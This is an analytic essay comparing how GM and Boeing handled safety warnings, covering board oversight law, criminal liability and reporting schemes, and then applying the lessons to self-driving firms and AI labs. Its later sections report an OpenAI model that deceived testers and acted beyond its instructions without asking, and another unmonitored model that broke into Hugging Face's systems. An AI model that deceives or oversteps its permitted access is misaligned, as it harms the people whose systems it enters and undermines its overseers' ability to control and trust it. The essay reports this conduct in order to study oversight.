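GM's board asked Valukas to find out, among other things, what the directors and certain senior executives had known. He concluded that nobody told the board of any problem with the Cobalt's switch until February 2014. Glasscock (2015), a Delaware judge ruling on a lawsuit by GM shareholders in *In re General Motors Company Derivative Litigation*, summarized related findings that no single board committee was responsible for vehicle safety and that the directors rarely discussed individual recalls.

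Senator Richard Blumenthal called the Valukas report "the best report money can buy". The Center for Auto Safety's *CAS Letter to GM Investigator Anton Valukas re* (2014) was more specific, pointing to evidence that Valukas had left out. Carmakers must send NHTSA "early warning" reports of deaths and injuries that people blame on their vehicles, and GM had filed 2,039 of these on the cars it later recalled. From 2004 to 2007, 19 of its reports concerned deaths and named components that could be connected with the switch. NHTSA sent Gay Kent, GM's head of Product Investigations, requests for the underlying records on 17 of them.

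The omission weakens the Valukas report. The files show that a senior safety official was handling records of deaths in these cars years before the recall, but they don't show that the chief executive or any director saw those records. The group may also be right that GM's highest managers regarded stalling as a safety defect, but that doesn't prove they knew Cobalts were stalling.

Mary Barra, who became chief executive in January 2014, had received at least one warning about a related problem. According to Glasscock's summary of the complaint, she was told by email in October 2011, when she was in charge of product development, that NHTSA was coming to think a 2010 steering recall should have included 384,000 Ions. The shareholders said there was no sign that she acted on this. The emails were not about the ignition switch, so they don't contradict her account, but they gave her a reason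 to ask what else was wrong with the Ion.

By May 2012, a GM vice president knew about the switch. The vice president had agreed to act as executive champion and, at a meeting with GM's safety director and its recall lawyer, heard an electrical engineer explain why the airbags were failing. The U.S. Attorney for the Southern District of New York did not say whether this vice president was one of the three who could order a recall. Valukas is probably right that the board and the chief executive did not know about the switch, but the warning did reach an executive.

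GM's leaders had pleaded ignorance before. Jennings and Trautman write that John Gordon, the company's president in the 1960s, seemed unaware that its Corvair was unstable, although GM faced more than 100 lawsuits over the car by October 1965 and motoring magazines had written about it. Their account draws on Ralph Nader's *Unsafe at Any Speed*, a source hostile to GM. Still, if the account is roughly correct, a GM president could miss a defect that readers of those magazines might have known about.

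There is little evidence that anyone at Boeing above the 737 MAX programme knew how dangerous MCAS was before the Lion Air crash in October 2018. Michael Teal and Keith Leverkuhn, who ran the programme, said they had not known the most important facts either. After the crash, Boeing's leaders knew that a false sensor reading could make MCAS push the nose down, and the directors also received a letter from Ed Pierson about the factory.

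In September 2022 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) charged Boeing and its former chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, with misleading investors. The SEC said that both had known after the first crash that MCAS was a continuing safety problem, yet had assured the public that the 737 MAX was as safe as any aircraft that had ever flown. Boeing paid $200 million and Muilenburg $1 million, without admitting or denying the findings. Muilenburg had left the company with about $62 million in shares and pension benefits. The SEC regulates what companies tell investors, so it had no power to punish him for leaving the aircraft in service.

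### What directors owe their shareholders

Both companies are incorporated in Delaware, whose law gives directors a duty of oversight. They must set up a system that alerts them to the company's central risks, and act on its warnings. Lawyers often call a suit for breach of this duty a Caremark claim, after a 1996 case. Shareholders sue on the company's behalf, and any money they win goes to the company, not to people hurt by its products.

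A board normally decides whether its company should sue, so before a trial the shareholders had to show that most of GM's directors faced a substantial risk of personal liability and could not decide fairly. GM had excused its directors from paying damages for carelessness, as Delaware allows, so the shareholders had to allege specific facts suggesting bad faith. They could have met that requirement by showing that the directors had set up no reporting system at all, or had set one up and consciously ignored it.

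Judge Glasscock dismissed the suit in June 2015. According to the shareholders' own complaint, GM's board received reports about quality, read letters from dissatisfied customers and reviewed a list of the company's 25 biggest risks, including a major or chronic product problem that led to a large recall. The shareholders' argument amounted to saying that GM should have had a better reporting system, and the judge held that this did not show it had no system at all. He accepted that the directors might have been negligent, but even gross negligence would not have made them personally liable.

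The board's arrangements for overseeing risk were unimpressive. In 2010 it created a committee on finance and risk and appointed a chief risk officer, who acknowledged in an early presentation that GM had lacked a "consistent and structured approach" to managing important risks. A year later the board gave his duties to the company's auditor. In August 2012, while engineers and lawyers were discussing the switch outside the recall process, the board abolished the finance and risk committee and gave its work to the audit committee. The shareholders argued that this would leave the auditor checking his own work. Glasscock regarded the changes as ordinary business decisions, whether or not they were wise.

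He also rejected an argument based on the GM nod, the company's habit of agreeing to things and not doing them. The shareholders' lawyers could suggest no motive for the directors to neglect their duty, so they argued that this habit had spread to the boardroom. The judge found nothing in the board's documents to support this. He ruled before the shareholders could question any director under oath, and he added that he was describing the GM in their complaint, not necessarily the real company. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld his ruling in *In Re General Motors Company* (2016), one day after hearing the appeal.

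Glasscock's reasoning is weakest where it treats quality reports as safety reports. He observed that quality in cars "necessarily invokes safety issues". GM's engineers had assumed the opposite and classified the Cobalt's stalling as a matter of customer satisfaction, so a director could read every report on warranty costs without learning that the car was killing people.

Delaware's courts have since become less willing to accept that kind of reporting. In 2019 the state's Supreme Court revived a suit against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker whose products had caused a fatal listeria outbreak. Blue Bell's managers handled food safety, but its board had no system of its own for monitoring it. The justices held that directors must make a good-faith effort to oversee a risk so central to the business.

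Two years later, Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn applied this reasoning to Boeing. She accepted, for the purposes of an early ruling, that no board committee had been responsible for aircraft safety and that managers were not required to report on it regularly to the directors. According to The D&O Diary's *Del. Court Substantially Denies Boeing Duty of Oversight Claim Dismissal Motion* (2021), she found that shareholders had adequately alleged that the board had no way of overseeing safety before the Lion Air crash and ignored warnings between that crash and the Ethiopian one.

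The difference between the GM and Boeing rulings had more to do with what the boards could document than with how well they performed. GM's directors escaped a trial because they had minutes and slides about risk, even though their system had missed a deadly defect for years. For lawyers advising boards, the lesson was partly about records. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Weil Gotshal Discusses Boeing Decision and Board Oversight of Product Safety Risks* (2021) stressed the need to document safety oversight in a form that directors can hand over when shareholders demand the company's records. Directors therefore have a reason to want safety discussions in the minutes, whereas GM's engineers had come to think that taking notes at a safety meeting was dangerous for the company.

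A board could satisfy this rule with a well-documented but useless committee. Still, a safety committee that meets regularly gives people chances to ask awkward questions, and Boeing's board had no such committee before 2019.

Boeing's directors settled before trial for $237.5 million in November 2021, and their insurers paid. Weinstein, Epstein and colleagues (2021), in *Boeing*, place the case among several recent ones in which product-safety disasters exposed independent directors to personal liability. But if an insurer covers the whole settlement, a director mainly risks embarrassment and a few unpleasant years of litigation. That is much less than "personal liability" suggests, though it may be enough to make directors careful.

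According to Potter Anderson's *In Re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*, Zurn let most of the claims against Boeing's directors proceed but dismissed those against its officers. The officers ran the company day to day and were more likely to know about its aircraft than the outside directors who supervised them.

In January 2023 another Delaware judge, Travis Laster, ruled that officers have a duty of oversight too. The case concerned sexual harassment at McDonald's, and the defendant was its former head of human resources. Laster held that officers must make a good-faith effort to gather information about their own part of the business, and must pass serious warnings upwards. They might also have to report a sufficiently alarming sign in someone else's area. Shareholders still have to prove bad faith, and the board usually decides whether to sue.

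This duty would have fit the case of GM's general counsel, Michael Millikin, better than a rule about directors. His lawyers received four warnings of punitive damages that he says he never saw. The settlement rules described in Glasscock's opinion made them easy for him to miss. A group of lawyers that met weekly could approve settlements of up to $1.5 million, and a second committee could approve up to $5 million. Only larger settlements needed Millikin's consent. The Georgia case, which revealed the change to the switch, settled for $5 million, the most the second committee could approve without him.

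That figure looks suspicious, but nothing in the record shows that anyone chose it to keep the case from him, and the threshold applied to every product case, not just those involving the Cobalt. A court would probably have called it a poor system rather than bad faith, as Glasscock did. But an officer who was personally accountable for what his department told him might have noticed that a dollar threshold could keep a fatal case from reaching him.

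### Why nobody at GM committed the obvious crime

Missing the five-day deadline for telling the government about a deadly defect was not a crime, as the U.S. Attorney for the Southern District of New York noted in the GM Statement of Facts, though most people would see knowing about the defect and not reporting it as the obvious crime in the case. The company had the duty to report, and no employee could carry it out until the three vice presidents had voted.

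The safety director knew about the defect but had no authority to report it. The vice presidents had that authority, but until the matter came to a vote they could say that nobody had asked them to decide. This division protected nearly everyone from personal liability. Companies have good reason to restrict who can decide on a recall, since they cannot have dozens of engineers announcing recalls on their own. But the law made nobody personally responsible for making sure that the vote took place.

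Charging GM with fraud and concealment let prosecutors combine several employees' actions into one account of the company's behaviour. To convict an individual, they would have needed to prove that person's own intent. One of the clearest individual acts was the removal of the word "stall" from a service bulletin in 2005, but the usual five-year time limit for federal crimes had long passed by 2014.

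Congress had come close to filling this gap in 2000, after crashes involving Ford vehicles with Firestone tyres. The TREAD Act, which introduced the early warning reports, allows up to 15 years in prison for misleading NHTSA in required reports about a defect that has killed or seriously injured someone. Its safe harbour protects people from punishment if they did not know at the time that the violation would lead to such harm, and if they correct the report within a reasonable time.

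But the prison term applies to deception in those reports, not to a late recall, so a manager who says nothing about a defect is safer than one who gives NHTSA a false answer. GM's refusals to answer NHTSA's questions about some fatal crashes carried little risk for whoever wrote them.

Preet Bharara, whose office prosecuted GM, saw the criminal charges as a last resort after self-policing and regulation had failed. Jennings and Trautman quote him as saying that prosecutors then arrive with "the blunt hammer", which "does get some attention in the Board room". It probably does, but GM paid the $900 million as a company, so the money ultimately came from shareholders who had no say in the recall.

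### Making ignorance a poor excuse

Under the responsible corporate officer doctrine, American food and drug law already punishes some executives for violations they did not know about. An officer commits a misdemeanour if the company breaks the law and the officer had the authority to prevent or correct the violation. Delegating the problem to someone else is no defence.

The leading case concerned John Park, the president of a supermarket chain with 36,000 employees. Inspectors found rats in one of its warehouses. Park said that he had asked the responsible vice president to deal with the problem and did not see what more he could have done. A jury convicted him, and he was fined $250. The Supreme Court upheld the conviction in 1975, reasoning that people who run a food company must look for violations as well as correct them. An officer can avoid conviction by showing that he was powerless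 to prevent the violation.

The penalty can be harsher than Park's. In 2016 a federal appeals court upheld three-month prison terms for two egg producers, Austin and Peter DeCoster, over a salmonella outbreak. Prosecutors had not shown that either man knew the eggs were contaminated.

The doctrine does not cover late car recalls, but it would have suited GM's recall procedure. Because the three vice presidents could have ordered a recall at any of their weekly meetings, the doctrine would have given them a strong reason to ask what Product Investigations was working on and how long each case had been open. In 2012, a truthful answer would have included an airbag investigation that began the previous summer. The director over Product Investigations could not order a recall but could put the switch on the weekly review's agenda, and so would have struggled to claim to be powerless.

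Punishing executives for every defect in a machine with 30,000 parts would be unreasonable. A fairer offence would be failing to report a serious defect that the company had found, or could have found with reasonable effort. Even then, a vice president could go to prison because a subordinate lied convincingly. Frightened managers might also report every minor fault to their superiors to protect themselves, making the important reports harder to pick out. And a company could name someone expendable as its responsible officer.

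Blumenthal proposed a narrower criminal offense in July 2014, the month he questioned Millikin about the switch. His Hide No Harm bill, which Congress never passed, would have allowed up to five years in prison for corporate officers who knew that a product was seriously dangerous and knowingly failed to tell the government and the people at risk.

The bill would have given the people who learned about the switch in the spring of 2012 a strong reason to report it, whatever GM's procedure required. But it required actual knowledge, so on Valukas's account it would not have applied to Barra, Millikin or the board. The vice president whom the recall lawyer approached that May would have had to act within days of hearing the engineer's evidence or risk prison, and could have avoided that risk by declining the meeting.

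### Does liability teach people not to ask?

Jennifer Arlen, a law professor, explained the general problem in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (1994). In her model, a company must pay for crimes its employees commit. Monitoring employees more closely reduces the number of crimes, but it also produces evidence that makes the authorities more likely to discover those that remain. A company that cares only about its expected fines will compare the two effects.

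Suppose that without monitoring, employees commit ten safety violations a year and the authorities discover one in ten. If the fine for each discovered violation is $20 million, the company expects to pay $20 million a year. With monitoring, employees commit six violations, but the company's own records help the authorities discover three in ten, so the expected fines rise to $36 million (6 × 0.3 × $20 million). The company is $16 million worse off even though monitoring prevented four violations.

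Raising the fine doesn't help. If it doubles to $40 million, the company expects to pay $40 million without monitoring and $72 million with it, so the extra fines it expects from monitoring double as well. The company would do better to monitor if the authorities reduced the fine for violations it found and reported itself. With a reduced fine of $5 million, it would expect to pay $9 million with monitoring, compared with $20 million without it at the original fine.

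The same reasoning applies to an executive deciding whether to open a report. If the law punishes only those who knew, the executive is legally safer leaving it unread. The reasoning also applies to an engineer deciding whether to write the report.

GM's history offers some support. The engineer who calculated the cost of deaths in fuel fires in 1973 wrote a memo that plaintiffs could use against the company for decades. According to Jennings and Trautman, a GM lawyer who found it in 1981 wrote that the engineer's documents were among "the potentially most harmful and most damaging" that the company could produce. GM later told courts that the memo reflected only one man's thinking. That defence failed in 1998, when the lawyer's note came out in a Florida case over the death of a 13-year-old boy, and the jury awarded his family $33 million. A GM employee could reasonably conclude that it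 was unwise to write frankly about a danger, or about a colleague's memo on one.

Parts of the ignition switch case also fit Arlen's model. As long as no vote was held, the company could say it had not determined that the switch was a safety defect. The training that discouraged words such as "defect" fits the model too. At Boeing, Muilenburg left Forkner's messages to the lawyers. This may have been ordinary delegation by a busy chief executive, but it also allowed him to say later that he had not known the details.

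But the model works best for violations that stay hidden unless somebody looks for them. The ignition switch defect kept coming to light because people kept crashing. A state trooper, a university team and several plaintiffs' lawyers worked out what was wrong without help from GM's investigation. Ignoring the deaths did not reduce their number, and each year of delay added to what GM would eventually pay, so a company that understood this would have wanted to know as early as possible. GM's lawyers asked for an investigation in 2011 partly because the claims were becoming expensive, the opposite of what the model predicts.

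A strong argument on the other side is that executives who are liable for what they could have discovered can't protect themselves by staying ignorant or declining a meeting. Their easiest protection is to ask questions and record the answers. Park's conviction depended on this kind of liability, and the duty of oversight is a weaker form of it. Such liability also helps honest subordinates, because an executive who might be punished for missing a danger will be grateful to the person who points it out.

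On 19 March 2012, GM's board had an unusually good chance to ask about customer deaths. Four days earlier, six GM employees had met to discuss why the investigation into the Cobalt's airbags was making so little progress. On the 19th, the board's finance and risk committee received a presentation that listed "[q]uality incidents resulting in customer death/injury" among the events that could expose GM to risk. According to Glasscock, the presentation listed "[n]one" under action required by the board. The shareholders' lawyers found it shocking that no director asked why customers were dying.

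The judge pointed out that the presentation also named people responsible for reducing each risk, so the directors had some reason to think the matter was being dealt with. But asking for a list of the deaths and the state of each investigation could have led them to the engineer who had been tracking Cobalt crashes since 2007. By the end of that month, his colleagues also knew the probable cause. A director who could be held personally liable for failing to ask would have been more likely to ask. It is less certain that GM's managers would have given a full answer, since they were about to spend nearly two years preparing one for NHTSA.

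At Boeing, personal liability would have had its best chance to help in March 2016, when Teal approved the stronger version of MCAS. If he had been liable for what he could easily have found out, he would have had good reason to ask what would happen if the software activated by mistake. But the answer might still have reassured him, because his colleagues wrongly believed that an ordinary crew would respond in four seconds.

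After the Lion Air crash, Boeing's directors had to decide whether an aircraft with a known fault should keep flying, and they needed little more information to do so. Zurn's ruling suggests that a director who leaves such a decision entirely to management takes a legal risk, but she issued it two and a half years after the second crash. Directors who already believed they had to oversee safety would probably have demanded more than management's assurance that the aircraft was safe. They might still have accepted the FAA's decision not to ground it.

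These examples suggest that holding people liable for failing to find out about safety problems would be more useful than holding them liable for what they knew. It would have encouraged GM's directors and Boeing's programme managers to ask questions where they asked too few. It would do little for people lower down, who already knew about the problems and needed a safe way to speak up.

### What happens when the law protects people who report

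For half a century, aviation has tried protecting people from punishment when they report safety problems. In December 1974, a TWA crew approaching Washington misunderstood an instruction and descended too early. The plane hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same kind of instruction and narrowly missed the same terrain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

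The FAA responded by creating the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to report mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences, so NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over the reports the next year. NASA's staff remove names and other identifying details before sharing a report. If the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, it will not impose a penalty on a pilot who reported it to NASA within ten days. The protection does not cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents, and a pilot with another violation in the past five years cannot use it.

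Airlines later added Aviation Safety Action Programs, in which a small committee from the airline, the FAA and usually the employees' union reviews each employee's report. The committee can require retraining or a repair, and the airline and the FAA generally agree not to punish an honest mistake. The FAA learns of problems directly, which would have been an improvement on relying on Boeing's authorized representatives.

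NASA's reporting scheme has received about two million reports, and staff have turned many of them into alerts about confusing charts, runways and equipment. American airline travel became far safer over the same period, but aircraft, training and air traffic control also improved, so it is hard to say how much the reports contributed. The number of reports is a bad measure of danger because it depends on who knows about the scheme and has time to write.

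Another limit of NASA's reporting system is that NASA cannot ground an aircraft. The system made it safe for pilots to report problems with the 737 MAX, and some did. In November 2018, after the Lion Air crash, an American airline captain reported that the aircraft's flight manual was "inadequate and almost criminally insufficient". Other pilots reported that the nose had dropped unexpectedly after take-off, although their accounts did not match a failure of MCAS. The FAA could have grounded the 737 MAX but left it in service until after the second crash.

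Companies can also abuse leniency. The FAA lets airlines avoid fines by disclosing their own violations if they stop and correct them. In March 2007 Southwest Airlines told the agency that it had missed inspections for cracks on 46 of its older 737s, then kept flying them for several days. An FAA supervisor who was friendly with the airline accepted the disclosure anyway. After two FAA inspectors told Congress, the agency proposed a fine of $10.2 million, and Southwest settled for $7.5 million. The promise of leniency led Southwest to report the missed inspections promptly, but the report did not make passengers safer while the FAA failed to enforce the requirement to stop the violation.

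Hospitals have tested a version that keeps civil damages. In 2001 the University of Michigan's hospitals began investigating injuries to patients, telling the patients what had gone wrong and offering compensation when the care had been at fault. They still defended care they considered reasonable. Many lawyers expected admitting mistakes to bring more claims.

After the University of Michigan's hospitals began a programme of disclosing medical errors, new claims fell from about 7.0 to 4.5 a month for every 100,000 patient encounters, Allen Kachalia and colleagues found in *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program* (2010). Lawsuits fell from 2.1 to 0.75, and the hospitals' costs also fell. The study compared one system with its own past, while malpractice claims were also falling elsewhere in the state. In 2018 Kachalia and others compared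 four Massachusetts hospitals that had adopted similar programmes with hospitals that had not. New claims and legal costs improved at some of the four, and none did worse.

These studies measured claims and costs, not injuries, so they don't show whether patients became safer. They do weaken the argument that a company must keep quiet to protect itself in court. But a hospital is in a different position from a carmaker, because it usually admits one mistake to one patient. If GM had admitted in 2012 that the switch disabled the airbags, the admission would have been to the owners of more than two million cars.

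Protection for people who report would have been most useful to those who had made an honest mistake and discovered it later. In November 2016 Forkner realized that he had unknowingly given the FAA wrong information. An airline pilot in a similar position could have filed a report and kept his licence. Forkner had no equivalent procedure, although he could still have written to the agency. But besides worrying about legal punishment, he expected Boeing to blame him if the 737 MAX lost its training level, and a promise from the FAA not to penalize him would not have prevented that.

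When GM's investigator asked Ray DeGiorgio in early 2012 whether the switch had changed, a promise of protection might have persuaded him to check his files and admit that it had. He says he did not remember the change, in which case the promise would have made little difference. If he was lying, the aviation schemes would not have covered him, and it is hard to see why GM should have. Yet GM needed his answer more than it needed to punish him, because without it the investigators spent another year wondering why the newer cars were safe.

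## What AI developers can take from the two cases

Companies that build AI systems have already mishandled safety warnings much as GM and Boeing did. Two well-documented examples involve self-driving cars, and one happened at a GM subsidiary.

### Cruise and Uber

On 2 October 2023 a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, GM's self-driving unit. The Cruise car ran over her and stopped. Its software failed to detect that she was underneath, so the car tried to pull over and dragged her more than 20 feet.

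Cruise staff described the crash to NHTSA in a video call the next morning and did not mention the dragging. They tried to play a video that showed it, but technical trouble kept that part from playing. That afternoon Cruise filed a written report that also left out the dragging, although NHTSA had asked for details of what happened after the crash. Cruise sent the agency the full video the same day. But Cruise did not correct its account, even in another report ten days after the crash, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*.

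Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which found that nobody had set out to mislead regulators and blamed technical difficulties, bad decisions and misplaced priorities, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). In a passage quoted by Fortune (2024), the firm also criticized poor leadership, a lack of coordination and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. *Cruise's Handling of the October Incident*, by the lawyer Cecilia Ziniti (2024), describes a lapse that would have been familiar at GM, noting that none of the 75 employees in the crisis chat channel watched the full video for hours after it became available.

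Less than ten months after that report, Cruise admitted to a federal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. That admission is hard to reconcile with the law firm's finding. A company may accept a charge to end a case, so the admission doesn't prove that any particular employee meant to deceive. But as with the Valukas report, readers should be cautious when a firm hired by the company clears its people of bad intent.

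Cruise paid small fines of $500,000 in the criminal case and $112,500 to California's utilities regulator, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*. CarPro describes a separate settlement with NHTSA that required a plan for better reporting. California's suspension of Cruise's licence to run driverless cars was the greater penalty. Unlike GM in 2012, Cruise reported within a day, so a short deadline did not solve the problem. The regulator also needed a complete account, and someone at Cruise needed to check the report against the video.

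Uber received a plainer warning. On 13 March 2018 Robbie Miller, a manager in its self-driving unit, sent an 890-word email to the head of the unit, other executives and lawyers, warning that the software was dangerous and that backup drivers lacked proper training or kept their jobs after repeated mistakes (Efrati, *How an Uber Whistleblower Tried to Stop Self-Driving Car Disaster*). Miller wrote that a car had been damaged "nearly every other day in February" (SiliconANGLE, *Email reveals Uber execs were aware of safety issues before fatal crash*, 2018). He complained that Uber had not properly investigated near misses (Computing, *Uber manager raised concerns about self-driving vehicle programme*). Five days after the email, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona.

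Five days was too little time to fix the software or retrain the drivers, but Uber could have parked its cars in an afternoon, and Miller had written to people who could order that. Like Ed Pierson at Boeing, he described the general condition of an operation, and executives can always put off looking into such a complaint. The backup driver in Tempe had been streaming a television show on a phone. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, but they charged the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The driver was the only person to face a criminal penalty and had almost no power over how Uber ran its tests.

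### Who can stop a release

The leading AI labs publish documents describing who decides whether a model is safe enough to release. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* gives the first judgment to a Safety Advisory Group of leaders from across the company. The group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. In 2024, OpenAI gave that committee the authority to delay a launch, Peters reported in The Verge, and company leaders brief it on the safety tests of major models.

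In principle this arrangement is better than GM's, because the release procedure requires a safety judgment, whereas at GM an engineer first had to get a problem into the recall procedure. But the executives who can reject a safety recommendation are also responsible for the company's products and revenue, as Michael Teal was for the 737 MAX's budget and schedule. The board committee could correct them, but it can act only on the information it receives, much of which comes from those executives.

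Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has divided the decision differently. Version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025, gave the decision to the chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer". Staff could report breaches of the policy to that officer anonymously, and reports about the officer's conduct could go to the board.

OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* in 2026 to meet its legal duties in California and the European Union. The framework lists "employee escalation" as one of several ways for OpenAI to learn of a possible safety incident, alongside automated monitoring and user complaints. An internal plan then sets out how to rate the incident's severity and which teams to notify. The framework's description of this process sets no deadline for answering the employee who raised the concern.

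The framework also requires OpenAI to write down why it considers a model's remaining risk acceptable, and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that reasoning. Boeing's low severity grades for MCAS depended on pilots responding within about four seconds. If Boeing had written that condition down, someone would have had a reason to revisit the grades after the slow simulator run.

In August 2026 OpenAI acted on an uncertain warning. After testing an unreleased model called Astra, it announced that it "cannot rule out" that the model had reached "critical", OpenAI's highest risk level for hacking. It published this conclusion the day after reaching it. OpenAI also slowed development of Astra and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). GM's engineers, by contrast,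 had waited for a complete explanation of the switch before they would ask for a recall.

But another of OpenAI's unreleased models had just broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI admitted that nobody had been monitoring that model, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. It paused some training for two weeks, put its largest training run on hold and began to rewrite the Preparedness Framework. In the same month, it dissolved the team responsible for preparing for catastrophic risks and gave the work to other groups, according to a machine-written summary, OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026). This change could put safety specialists closer to the people building the models, but it could also lead each group to assume that another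 is responsible, as in the GM salute.

### The model OpenAI did not release

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, explained that the model had shown high levels of deception in tests. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that the model was also willing to go beyond what it had been asked to do without asking for further directions.

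OpenAI had good commercial reasons to release GPT-6.1 Astra, because people expected it to be much better at handling tasks without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). That expectation also made the warning easy to explain away, since a model that does more on its own will sometimes do more than the user wanted. A product team could have called the problem over-enthusiasm, much as GM's engineers called a stall an inconvenience.

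Instead, the bad result stopped the release. The tests were already part of the procedure, so no employee had to persuade a committee to investigate. An executive responsible for safety then defended the decision in public. This is the best example from an AI lab of a warning that worked, though the circumstances made the decision easier. OpenAI was under scrutiny after the Hugging Face breach, and it had released GPT-6 Astra only weeks earlier, so it still had a new model to sell. It would be stronger evidence that warnings work if a lab shelved its only new model while a competitor was ahead.

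David Robinson, who had led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, was not reassured, and he resigned in early October after three and a half years. In an essay in The Atlantic, he argued that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's rush from launch to launch left too little room for care, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He told NPR that the company's "culture is broken" (Simon, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*).

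Robinson mainly criticized what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, in which it releases a model, looks for problems and improves the safeguards. In a passage quoted by Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), he wrote that this "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures grow as the systems become more capable. He wants labs to have layers of backup like those at nuclear power plants and busy airports. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

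The reply does not answer his complaint, since a company can improve its safeguards after every failure and still have a larger failure next time. But the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra counts against the broadest version of the complaint, because OpenAI found that problem before release. Both news accounts describe a complaint about pace and method, not about a particular warning that managers buried, so his resignation is weak evidence that OpenAI's employees cannot get a concern to its top managers. Bot Mutiny also mentions reports that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. If the allegation is true, the dismissals may have been justified, but colleagues who don't know the facts could still reach the same conclusion as Steven Oakley at GM.

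### The warning about Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, most of them at a school, and then herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier. News outlets soon reported that its staff had wanted to warn the police.

OpenAI has confirmed part of this. Its vice president of global policy wrote to Canada's AI minister that an automated system had detected the account in June 2025 and that people had then reviewed it, partly to decide whether to tell the police (O'Leary, 2026). The reviewers did not find "credible and imminent planning", OpenAI's threshold for a referral. The Wall Street Journal reported that about a dozen employees had debated whether to refer the account to the police.

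The sources disagree about who decided against a referral to the police. *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town where OpenAI failed to alert police* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) attributes the decision to the group itself, while The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs* attributes it to management. In September 2026, British Columbia sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, alleging that safety staff recommended calling the police and that leaders did not act (Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting*, 2026). Other lawsuits claim that the global affairs team, led by the political strategist Chris Lehane, blocked the recommendation. OpenAI denies this, according to *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026).

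It is therefore well established that employees discussed a warning, but not that anyone overruled them. If the lawsuits are right, escalation failed because a team concerned with the company's reputation stopped a safety recommendation. If OpenAI is right, the reviewers correctly applied a rule that was too narrow, which is closer to how GM's weekly review handled stalling in 2005. The lawsuits may resolve this by revealing the internal messages, unless OpenAI pays to settle first.

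OpenAI has since changed the rule. According to O'Leary, the company no longer requires a user to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before it refers a case, and it would have reported this account under the new criteria. She also disclosed that the shooter had opened a second account, which OpenAI's system for catching banned users had missed. Altman apologized to the town in April.

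A lower threshold for referring users to the police has risks that a car recall does not. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, many of whom write fiction or describe violent thoughts they will never act on, and a police visit can do serious harm. *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (Geist, 2026) argues for openness about how companies make these decisions instead of more referrals. A company could lower its threshold and also publish it, along with the number of cases in which reviewers disagreed.

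### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The EU's rules for the most capable general-purpose models come from its AI Act and a voluntary code of practice that explains how to comply. All three require developers to report serious incidents.

| Law | Deadline for reporting | Largest penalty |
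|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| European Union | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

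Under each of these laws, the company has the duty to report and pays the penalty. No engineer or executive faces a fine or prison for failing to report. American car safety law has the same gap, so people at GM could know about a defect without any personal duty to report it.

Governor Kathy Hochul described New York's deadline as running from when a developer determines that an incident has occurred. GM's five-day deadline also ran from a determination, which the company put off for 20 months. California's deadline runs from discovery, which is harder to postpone, although a company can still argue about what it had discovered.

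The definitions leave out many serious harms. California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Each 737 MAX crash would have met that threshold, but GM's ignition switch would not have, whichever death count one accepts, because its victims died one or two at a time. California separately requires a report if a developer loses control of a model and someone is hurt. A shooting by a user who had talked to a chatbot would not normally meet either test.

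SB 53 is stronger on internal warnings. Large developers must give certain employees an anonymous way to report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. The company must tell the employee every month what it is doing about the report, and must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. An officer accused of wrongdoing does not see the accusation. Under such a rule, Boeing would have had to answer Pierson.

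But these rights belong only to employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who comes across a danger while working on something else may not qualify. California's general whistleblower law protects other employees who report illegal conduct, but a model can be dangerous without anyone having broken the law. An EU directive protects whistleblowers who report breaches of the AI Act.

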